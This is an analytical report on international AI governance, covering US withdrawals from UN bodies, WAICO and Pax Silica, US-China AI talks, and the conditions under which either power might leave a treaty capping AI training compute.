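None of the 66 bodies that the United States decided to leave in January 2026 exists mainly to govern AI, but several of them do some work on it:

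- **UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD)** published a long report on AI and development in 2025. It also helps to organise a yearly UN forum on digital policy.
- **The Freedom Online Coalition**, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, has issued joint statements on AI.
- **The United Nations University** does research on AI policy.
- **The UN System Chief Executives Board** coordinates what UN agencies do about AI.

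The word "leave" is misleading for some of these bodies. President Trump's memorandum defined withdrawal from a UN body as ending participation or funding, as far as the law allows. The Chief Executives Board, for example, consists of the heads of UN agencies, not states, so the United States had no membership to give up.

The United States stayed in bodies that matter more for AI. One is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which develops technical standards and had an American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, in July 2026. Another is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that adopted an influential set of AI principles in 2019. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas noticed that the list did not include organisations in which the United States has special power, and this seems to be true of AI bodies too.

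UNESCO is a more serious loss because it has its own global text on AI, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its members adopted the recommendation in November 2021, when the United States was outside the organisation. The United States rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026, but leaving UNESCO will not be a withdrawal from the recommendation, which is non-binding.

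When the United States leaves UNESCO, it will no longer have to report on what it has done about UNESCO's recommendations, as the constitution requires of members. It will also lose its vote on any revision of the AI recommendation. American officials and companies will remain free to follow the recommendation, and other countries may still use it when they write their own laws, so the United States could still encounter UNESCO's standards abroad.

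### Why there is so little withdrawal to study

Most of these agreements are non-binding, so a government that dislikes one can drop it without giving notice. Natorski finds that governments still make the main decisions in AI diplomacy, even though many companies and campaigners take part, and that they have chosen to do so through non-binding texts.

The G7's recent conduct shows how hard it can be to tell whether states have left an AI agreement. In 2023 the group of large rich democracies adopted the Hiroshima Process, which includes a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. In May 2026, on the margins of a meeting of G7 technology ministers, the process received an update to its system for company reports. The texts that G7 leaders issued at Évian a month later did not mention the process, according to Tanner and colleagues. The omission could have meant a loss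 of interest or simply a crowded agenda. With a treaty, an observer could have checked whether any state had given notice of withdrawal.

Refusals to sign are easier to see, but they are weak evidence about withdrawal. A state loses very little by refusing a declaration, but it may lose inspections, trade or a rival's restraint by leaving a working treaty. The United States' refusal in Paris shows that it disliked the text, but not how much it would give up to leave an agreement it had joined.

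The main exception is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), a real treaty that is open to states outside Europe that helped to negotiate it. The United States signed it in September 2024. A party can leave with three months' notice. States that took no part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only if every party consents, so membership is fairly closed. But the convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, leaves out national defence, and does not limit what a country can build. If the United States never ratifies it, that will be a fairly uninformative case of a state not joining, rather than leaving.

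### Fifteen AI instruments compared

There is no record of withdrawals, but Guey and colleagues tried to measure how closed or one-sided the existing agreements are. They used public documents to score fifteen prominent international instruments and institutions from four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, universal UN bodies, regional strategies from developing countries, and initiatives led by China.

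The coding scheme sorts bodies into four main categories by who can join. Entry is "values-gated" if members must share certain political values, "capability-gated" if they must have certain capacities, "regional", or "universal-open". Breadth runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for universal membership. Formalisation runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for published founding rules, a permanent staff, the body's own funds, a voting procedure and a clear list of members.

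They also scored how strongly each text emphasises certain principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that stressed only rights and safety would score −2, and one that stressed only the other three would score +3. These are the results:

| Instrument or institution | Entry | Breadth | Orientation | Formalisation |
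|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Universal-open | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Universal-open | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | 0.33 | +1.5 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Universal-open | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Universal-open | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
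| ASEAN guide | Regional | 0.33 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Seoul declaration | Club | 0.55 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | 0.60 | −1.0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Values-gated | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| OECD principles | Capability-gated | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Values-gated | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Values-gated | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Values-gated | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
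| EU AI Act | Regional | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

The four bodies that screen members for their values have an average orientation of −1.25, compared with about +1.1 for the four universal ones. The bodies that screen their members therefore tend to be the most concerned with rights and safety. Guey and colleagues conclude that China designed WAICO to fill a gap, since no established global body was both open to any sovereign state and focused on development.

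These scores give some support to the view that AI governance is a Western club. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies puts development at the centre of its agenda, and most score zero for it. But the pattern is partly a product of the method. The orientation index includes openness, so a body that advertises its openness is likely to score highly on both orientation and breadth. The universal average also depends on two Chinese initiatives among the four universal bodies, and falls to +0.5 without them.

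The scores also depend on judgement, and nobody has tested whether a second team would reach the same ones. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, acknowledge this and have published their data. They admit too that founding statements are usually broader than negotiated law, which makes it risky to compare a Chinese announcement with the EU AI Act.

The study's largest limit is that it dates from June 2026, a month before WAICO was founded, so Guey and colleagues coded what China had promised. Their low formalisation score for WAICO is already out of date, since the organisation now has a founding agreement and known signatories. But they also predicted that mostly developing countries would join, and that membership would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020. Both predictions have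 held up so far. Of the 37 states that had signed by the end of July, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belonged to the partnership.

### WAICO

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. The full list of signatories published by the Russian agency RIA Novosti includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kazakhstan, but no member of the G7 or the European Union.

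Eight more states signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed the next day. By November there were 38 signatories.

Some experts who met to discuss the summer's summits called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary. They also said that few African states had taken part, which is doubtful, since ten of the original 29 signatories and three of the eight that signed in late July are African. The absence of India, the most populous developing country, from those 37 signatories was more striking. India had joined the American-led Pax Silica in February.

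Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the call of the "Global South", or developing countries, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His attendance and Chinese statements that treat the UN as the main place for making global rules make it harder to see WAICO as a rival to the UN.

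Guey and colleagues think WAICO may turn out to be "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position and then take it to larger forums. If so, it would give its members more voice in those forums without requiring them to leave any agreement. They also describe WAICO as competitive regime creation aimed at the Western clubs, but they think the caucus description fits better.

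After signing, states still had to approve the agreement. In November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China had become the first of the 38 to do so, through the standing committee of its legislature. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of who has joined. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reported that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gave the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two.

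The late signatures in July show that states could become signatories without attending the ceremony. It is less clear how WAICO will make decisions. Xinhua's account describes its aims but not how members vote, how later applicants join or how members can leave. These rules will matter more than open membership. If a few large funders controlled the budget and the votes, states could join freely but have little say in decisions, which is what Intelsat's members complained about in the 1960s. And if the agreement had no exit clause, members would be presumed under the Vienna Convention to have no right to withdraw.

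WAICO's planned work would also give a powerful state little reason to leave. Interfax listed its main functions as aligning technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and encouraging open-source development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technology and services. Members would give up very little, so even if all 38 signatories stayed for decades, that would not show that states would stay in an agreement that stopped them from training a more powerful model.

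### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica, a non-binding framework on technology supply chains. Ten partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

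WAICO offers membership to any sovereign state, while Pax Silica brings together partners that the United States trusts with its supply chains. But Pax Silica currently has more to offer. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for projects worth $1 million to $50 million each. One would help chips and minerals move through ports faster by certifying where they came from, starting with a trial in Panama.

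Several of the experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary questioned whether this was enough, because Pax Silica had no public roadmap and little money for its ambitions. They said many signatories instead wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American AI models. The signatories were worried because the US government had held up the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. A partner that joined for access and did not get it could fairly complain that the benefits were closed to it.

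A draft American letter went further and described membership in Pax Silica as incompatible with joining conflicting initiatives. It is unclear whether the United States sent it. If it did, smaller states could no longer treat Pax Silica and WAICO as separate sources of help. A government could still plausibly claim that the two do not conflict and that it was free to join both, because Pax Silica deals mainly with supply chains and WAICO with standards and access.

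Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July, three weeks after it joined Pax Silica. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, travelled to Shanghai and said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Kazakhstan also has a seat on a new ITU-backed commission of political leaders and technology executives. It appears to join every body that will admit it, which makes sense for a country that borders both Russia and China and also wants American technology and investment.

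Kazakhstan would be the natural test of the draft letter, but it could give in to pressure from a great power without formally withdrawing from anything. It could drop Pax Silica without any legal act, and if it had not yet ratified the WAICO agreement, it could drop WAICO by never ratifying it. A dataset of treaty exits would include neither decision, although either would show that the pressure had worked.

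The letter also poses a risk to the side that sends it, because demanding exclusive loyalty makes a framework more closed. States that had joined both groups to avoid taking sides would have to choose between them. Some would choose the United States, but others might decide that an open organisation was safer than one that could add conditions after they had joined.

### Washington and Beijing

In November 2026 the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which include the United States, China and Russia, adopted a text on using AI for people's benefit at their summit in Shenzhen. The text is probably not a treaty that sets common rules, as the Russian tabloid Komsomolskaya Pravda called it, because APEC works through voluntary commitments. Its adoption is another sign that the United States and China will accept a joint text on AI if it requires nothing of them.

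Bilateral talks between the United States and China could eventually matter more, since the two governments control most of the world's computing power for AI. Their officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Axios reported that the American side called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

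Neither the United States nor China can complain of being shut out of a dialogue between the two of them, but the other 191 members of the UN can. Some of those members may see a deal between the two leading powers much as France and China saw the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Still, the experts Tanner and colleagues consulted doubted that the UN could achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on specific issues, such as how to respond when an openly released model causes harm.

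In November 2026 the two governments also reached an unwritten understanding on human control. It is even weaker than a declaration, because each side can describe it differently, no third country can check which description is right, and neither side can prove that the other has broken it. Its advantages are that it needs no approval from a legislature and neither leader has to defend its wording at home. It may have been the most that either government was willing to accept.

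China has been willing to give up channels like these before. In August 2022 it cancelled several military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In both cases its complaint was about Taiwan, and it did not argue that the talks were biased. The AI incident channel could also fail over a dispute unrelated to AI. The understanding on human control could end with even less public notice, because outsiders have no text to compare with what either government does.

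## What would make the United States or China leave a binding AI agreement?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

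The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also restrict research into better training methods. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Existing AI systems could stay in use. An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first two members.

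Neither government has come close to accepting such a treaty, so everything below about who would leave it is inference.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap run from almost nothing to many years, mostly because they measure different things.

Finke uses Emberson's estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Emberson estimates the gap while both countries are advancing, whereas Scher and colleagues predict how long it would take to close if the United States stopped. The two figures should match only if Chinese companies kept up their pace with nobody ahead of them to learn from.

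It is uncertain what would make either country leave. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on a better model's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, according to AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If Chinese companies do rely on distillation, an American pause would slow them too, and they would need more than six months to catch up.

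Test scores can make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is, because developers choose which results to advertise. AP reports that Chinese models are, by some measures, as capable as American ones, and often cheaper. The Chinese company Moonshot claimed world-class results on several benchmarks for Kimi K3, a model it released in July 2026 (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* gives the background).

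The gap in chips looks much larger. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American export controls and gave no measurement. The UN panel's estimate that the United States has about five times China's computing power in large AI supercomputers also suggests a large gap, though it covers only the machines and not the quality of what companies build with them.

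China is probably months behind in models and perhaps years behind in chips. A low cap on training would make the chip gap matter much less. By a rough calculation, 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, which a large Chinese company could easily manage. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

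### What the two governments object to

President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He had sounded milder in a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails" but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He also claimed that China had no guardrails.

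These statements are compatible. Trump rejects rules from a global body and rules that would make the United States lose its lead. In principle, he could still accept a deal with China alone that preserved that lead. The draft treaty would not qualify, since Scher and colleagues admit that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

Chinese officials object to exclusive arrangements. In June, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "is not the exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). In July, Xi Jinping said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (DW). In August, the foreign ministry said that it opposed forcing countries to take sides (Caixin Global, *Business Brief (Aug. 20)*, 2026).

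Chinese officials also object to chip controls. In an unofficial translation by GMT8 Press (2025), China's Commerce Ministry complains that the United States "generalized national security and abused export controls" to restrain foreign companies. A year later, the ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

China's position on a slowdown is less clear than the headlines suggest. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development worldwide and for the United States to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Asked about this, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). But he did not comment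 directly on the proposals to slow down (Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*).

The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, more bluntly described Amodei's proposal as a plan to choke China's development first, widening the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. The newspaper was objecting to a slowdown with chip controls attached. None of these statements rules out a slowdown without those controls, and in his July speech Xi called for making AI "secure and controllable", according to the summary in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

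China also has a complaint about uneven rules. In August, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster demanded that, before any substantive talks, the United States prove its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules (Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026)). Such accounts don't always speak for the government, but China could easily repeat the demand inside a treaty.

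The draft's two-member council is the kind of closed arrangement that Chinese officials criticise. But China would be a member, so it would have to defend the council to the developing countries it has courted through WAICO.

### What each country would lose by leaving

The United States is currently better placed than China to do without an agreement, because it has most of the computing power, the strongest models and a group of partners. On 15 November it signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains with nine of them, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*).

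China would be in a weaker position than the United States outside an agreement, but its position may be improving. The most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent reported few Chinese orders for it, which he attributed to China building its own supply. As that supply grows, China would lose less by leaving a treaty.

Each country also depends on the other. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The United States needs Chinese rare-earth minerals, and shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025 (Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*). This dependence could keep both countries in a treaty, but only if the treaty eased some of the trade restrictions. If the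 United States kept all its chip controls after signing, it would have little left to take away from China for quitting. Lizzi C. Lee, an analyst quoted by AP, thinks both countries want to make sure that the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". If she is right, both are working to end the dependence that would discourage them from leaving.

Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless someone builds technical means of enforcement. He adds that reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI and countries without it still gain from trading with each other, which isn't certain. A government that expected AI to make its country nearly self-sufficient would worry much less about what its partners thought.

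Both countries would have as much influence over the treaty as they could hope for, but it would mostly be the power to block changes. If China wanted a higher cap, or the United States wanted tougher inspections, its main rival would have to agree. Russia was in a similar position when it needed NATO members to ratify the revised treaty on conventional forces.

Domestic politics make the United States the less predictable member. A president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking it, so one election could end a treaty that took years to ratify. Domestic politics can also move towards limits on AI. After Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, Trump said he was ready to work with them on safeguards, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. China's leadership changes less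 often, which probably makes its policy steadier, but outsiders would see little of an internal argument about leaving until the government had settled it. Democracies have left international organisations more often than autocracies, which is consistent with the United States being the less predictable of the two.

### If the cap froze China in second place

The draft lets countries keep using the models they already have. If the best of those were American and nobody could train anything larger, China would remain behind until better methods closed the gap.

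An invented example shows how long that could take. Suppose the best American model used 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the cap. Each year, better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The wait depends on how fast they do so:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time until a model trained at the cap matches the old American one |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
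| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 years |

The draft's limits on research are meant to slow these improvements, which would also keep China in second place for longer, perhaps eleven years instead of four. American negotiators would want strict limits to protect their country's lead, and China would have good reason to call the same limits biased.

China is more likely than the United States to leave in this situation. The closest precedent is Japan, which agreed in 1922 to limit its fleet to 60% of the size of the American one and gave notice twelve years later that it would withdraw. But China would know about its lower rank before signing, as India did when it decided not to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China is therefore more likely to refuse to join a freeze, or to join only if the United States dropped some chip controls.

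If China joined, it could be patient for a while, because a rising state can expect better terms later. The risk of it leaving would rise once its chip industry was good enough to make a race attractive, if the United States still refused to revise the terms. This inference would look wrong if China accepted a cap while the chip controls stayed in place, or if it became self-sufficient in chips and asked for no changes.

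### If the American lead shrank

An American government would see from the same table that its lead could disappear in as little as four years. The United States would then be more likely than China to leave, because it has said more plainly that it will not accept second place and could use its larger stock of chips for training again as soon as it was free of the cap.

The best precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States left it to build missile defenses that the treaty prohibited, and Russia had not treated the United States unfairly. The theory that declining powers leave agreements also suggests that states leave for reasons other than unfair treatment, though the statistical support for it is weak.

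There is a good argument that the United States would stay even so. If Bessent is right that China is many years behind in chips, the American advantage would last at least another two years. The government could accept a narrowing gap in models, knowing that it could pull ahead again by leaving later. That option loses value as Chinese chips improve, so the United States seems most likely to leave when officials believe that its advantage in chips is about to run out. A closing gap in models may not be enough by itself to make it leave.

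Before leaving, the United States would probably demand new terms and threaten to withdraw, as it did with the postal union. It might ask for tighter inspections of Chinese sites, or for permission to train larger models under supervision. If Chinese models caught up with American ones under some weaker agreement, and the American government neither threatened to leave nor asked for revisions, that would count strongly against this prediction.

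### If a third country caught up

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt worldwide, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Trump, however, told CBS that only the United States and China were in the contest (Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*).

Trump may be right about today's most advanced models, but a low cap makes it easier for an outsider to get ahead of the members. It would only have to train larger models than they were allowed to, and many governments could buy the several thousand chips needed. It could also move fast, as Finke notes that the quickest construction of a data centre for advanced AI took about four months.

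The members would probably try pressure before the United States or China left. The draft provides for export controls, sanctions, and even disrupting a dangerous project. Such pressure had mixed results in the Cold War. The superpowers kept some allies, such as South Korea and Poland, from building nuclear weapons, but France and China built them anyway.

If pressure failed, which country was more likely to leave would depend on whose partner the outsider was. If it were the United Arab Emirates or Japan, both of which signed the American-led declaration in November, China might suspect that American companies were doing abroad what the treaty stopped them from doing at home, and it would have the stronger reason to leave. If the outsider were close to China, or to nobody, the United States would probably leave first. It left the intermediate-range missile treaty partly because China was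 free to build what the treaty banned, and the United States had the industry to respond.

The nuclear test ban is the main case against this prediction, because its founders stayed in while France and China tested freely. However, the founders could still improve their own weapons through underground tests, while an AI cap that also restricted research would leave its members no similar way to advance. The prediction would need revising if the United States and China jointly cut off chips to an outsider and kept the cap in place.

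### How AI differs from battleships and missiles

An AI agreement can become a very different bargain without anyone breaking its rules, and a government could conclude that it was no longer the deal it had signed. One country may lead another in AI by only seven months, whereas a country's share of the world's battleships changed over years because each ship took years to build. A cap on computing operations also gets looser in practice every year, because the same amount of computing produces a better model.

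A cap on AI would also give its members a financial reason to leave, because it would mean giving up income. Finke assumes that they would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. Naval limits, by contrast, saved Japan money, which gave its treasury and moderate politicians a reason to defend them against the admirals. Budget officials helped keep Japan in its treaty, but they might be among the first to want to leave an AI agreement.

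Private companies train most advanced AI, whereas governments owned the battleships. These companies can lobby against a cap, move work abroad or break the rules without telling their governments. But in September 2026 the heads of some leading American companies were more willing to accept limits than their president was. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, while Trump called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax".

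The largest difference may be that cheating is easier. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see what a chip is calculating. Scher and colleagues would combine evidence from sources such as chip sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspectors with access to the chips. They would set a very low limit on unmonitored chips: 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They think verification is practical because the most advanced training needs thousands of specialised chips.

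If cheating is hard to detect, a dissatisfied member would have no need to leave, because it could break the agreement in secret. The Soviet Union belonged to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. Russia was accused of testing a banned missile while it was still a member of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. A state would gain more from cheating than from leaving openly, because its rival would stay restrained while it raced ahead, whereas leaving would end the agreement for both.

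The United States would probably find it harder than China to cheat in secret, because company employees can go to the press or to Congress. If unhappy with an agreement, it may therefore be more likely than China to leave openly rather than stay and cheat. This inference is weak, because the United States has kept large military programmes secret before, and reliable monitoring of chips would make cheating difficult for both countries.

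### Would fear of catastrophe keep them in?

If both governments believed that racing to build superintelligence could kill everyone, being frozen in second place would matter little by comparison. Finke makes a version of this argument, assuming that states joining a cap would fear AI as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when they accepted international inspectors they would otherwise have found intolerable. States willing to negotiate such a cap would probably share that fear.

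In another invented example, a small risk of catastrophe is enough to make leaving a bad choice. A government thinks that leaving would start a race it has a 70% chance of winning. It values winning at 10, losing at −10 and staying at 0, so the race is worth 4 to it. If the race could also end in a catastrophe, which the government values at −1,000, leaving becomes worse than staying once the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.4%. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%.

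But the example gives a government no reason to stay in the agreement if it doesn't believe the number, as when its president puts the risk near zero. When the CBS interviewer mentioned that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%, Trump replied that the risk was less real than people said and could be managed.

Which AI dangers a government fears also matters. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds the major powers converging on four: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that escapes its operators' control. It describes the last as the most debated. That is a problem for a treaty of this sort, because a government can fear the other three and still want to win the AI race. If it mainly worries about what terrorists or a rival would do with AI, being ahead looks like protection.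 In his essay, Amodei wanted a slowdown because AI might escape control, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger".

The agreement GCSP describes is also much looser than a cap. Several governments are settling on roughly 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for closer scrutiny of a model, whereas the draft treaty would ban training at a hundredth of that level.

Fear of catastrophe would keep a member in the treaty only while it trusted the inspections. If the United States or China came to believe that the other was secretly training a superintelligence, it would expect that staying could no longer prevent a catastrophe and would make it more likely to lose the race. Its fear might then make it leave sooner.

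## How can membership and exit rules lower the risk of withdrawal?

Negotiators can choose who may join an AI agreement, who votes in it and what a member must do before leaving, even though they can't control how fast Chinese chips improve or who wins the next American election. Political scientists call the study of such choices rational design, after a 2001 article by Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal. They assume that states pick an institution's rules to solve particular problems, so different problems should lead to different rules.

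The theory predicts a small membership when cheating is the main danger, because the group can keep out states that seem likely to cheat. It predicts a larger membership when the main dispute is over who gets what, because more members can offer each other more trades. Helfer adds that it predicts more flexible rules when the future is uncertain or the dispute over gains is severe. In an AI agreement, cheating would be easy, states would quarrel over the American lead, and the technology would be unpredictable. The theory therefore supports flexible rules, but it gives reasons for both a small and a large membership.

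### Starting small or starting wide

An agreement is deep if it makes its members change their behaviour a lot, and broad if it has many members. Depth and breadth can conflict, because reluctant members tend to vote for weak rules. In a 1998 article, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom recommended starting with the most willing states and admitting others later, as they become willing to accept stricter rules. Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that the conflict disappears if members can accept different obligations.

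An invented example illustrates both arguments. Seven states say how strict a limit on AI they want, on a scale from 0 to 10, and answer 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 3 and 2. If the founders need a single rule, they choose the middle answer, 4.

| Founders | Strictness of the rule | Total restraint |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, with one rule | 4 | 28 |
| The three keenest, with one rule | 8 | 24 |
| All seven, each following its own answer | 2 to 9 | 36 |

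The three keen states get a much stricter rule by starting alone, and they can admit a fourth once it will accept a limit of about 8. Gilligan's arrangement produces the most total restraint and excludes no state.

The combined effort of all members is the wrong measure if a single state can cause a catastrophe for everyone. Pollution cuts by some states help even when others make none, but a cap on dangerous AI fails if one capable state exceeds it. Differences in states' obligations make more sense when they reflect differences in capability. For example, states without large data centres could promise only to report their chip imports, while the United States and China accept caps and inspectors.

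Unequal duties can also look like bias, as they did to India in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoided this problem even though its duties were unequal. Its terms favour poorer members, while the NPT's favour stronger ones. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members agreed on a fund to pay those countries' extra costs. China and India, which had stayed out until then, joined within two years. Every UN member now belongs to the protocol, and none has left.

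The protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members also contributed to this success, as did the affordable substitutes that industry found for the chemicals, but nobody has a substitute for advanced AI.

Starting with a small group also has a drawback, because states that join later have to accept rules they didn't write. China would probably see an AI agreement founded by the United States and its allies as a Western club whose rules were already set. A small founding group would therefore need to include both the United States and China.

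Wide support at the start may not protect a treaty either. In *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, Nzelibe (2018) argues that treaties are more fragile if governments ratified them without a political fight. Exporters had to fight protectionists to win trade agreements and were then ready to defend them. Investment treaties passed easily through legislatures, so they had few committed defenders when governments began to lose cases and withdraw.

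Nzelibe adds that many consensus treaties are reciprocal only in form. Under an investment treaty, both countries promise not to seize foreign property without compensation, but the richer country's own laws usually forbid that already. The richer country accepts the duty partly so that the treaty won't appear biased. The poorer country discovers the imbalance when the treaty becomes costly, and knows that its partner can't respond in kind.

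This argument rests on a few cases and is mostly about consensus within countries, so it doesn't show that treaties with many members break down sooner. The trade example also looks weaker now that the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The point about defenders is still a useful warning for AI. If a frightened legislature approved a cap almost unanimously, the cap might have no organised supporters five years later, while AI companies would have a strong financial reason to attack it.

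### Who joins, who decides and who benefits

Most proposals for AI agreements are open about membership. They differ much more over who makes the decisions.

Scher and colleagues want every state to join their treaty, but they give nearly all the power to the United States and China. Either could veto any decision by the treaty's technical staff. Any training run above the monitoring threshold, in any member country, would need approval from both, given through on-site inspectors. Together they could amend the treaty without the other members, who could suggest amendments but not vote on them. A special inspection of a suspected site would need both countries' consent, so either could block an inspection of itself.

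The proposed council would start with only two countries because they dominate AI and because fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster. It could add members later, but at the start its decisions would be more closed than those of the NPT, whose members all vote on amendments.

The treaty does better on benefits. In a post about states that stay outside, MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty, suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would help poorer ones with technical support and with the costs of monitoring, which are heavier for a small economy. Outsiders would get no advanced chips and could not sell AI services to members. A small state might find this a good deal even without a vote, but it would depend on two governments continuing to honour it.

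Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement. It isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

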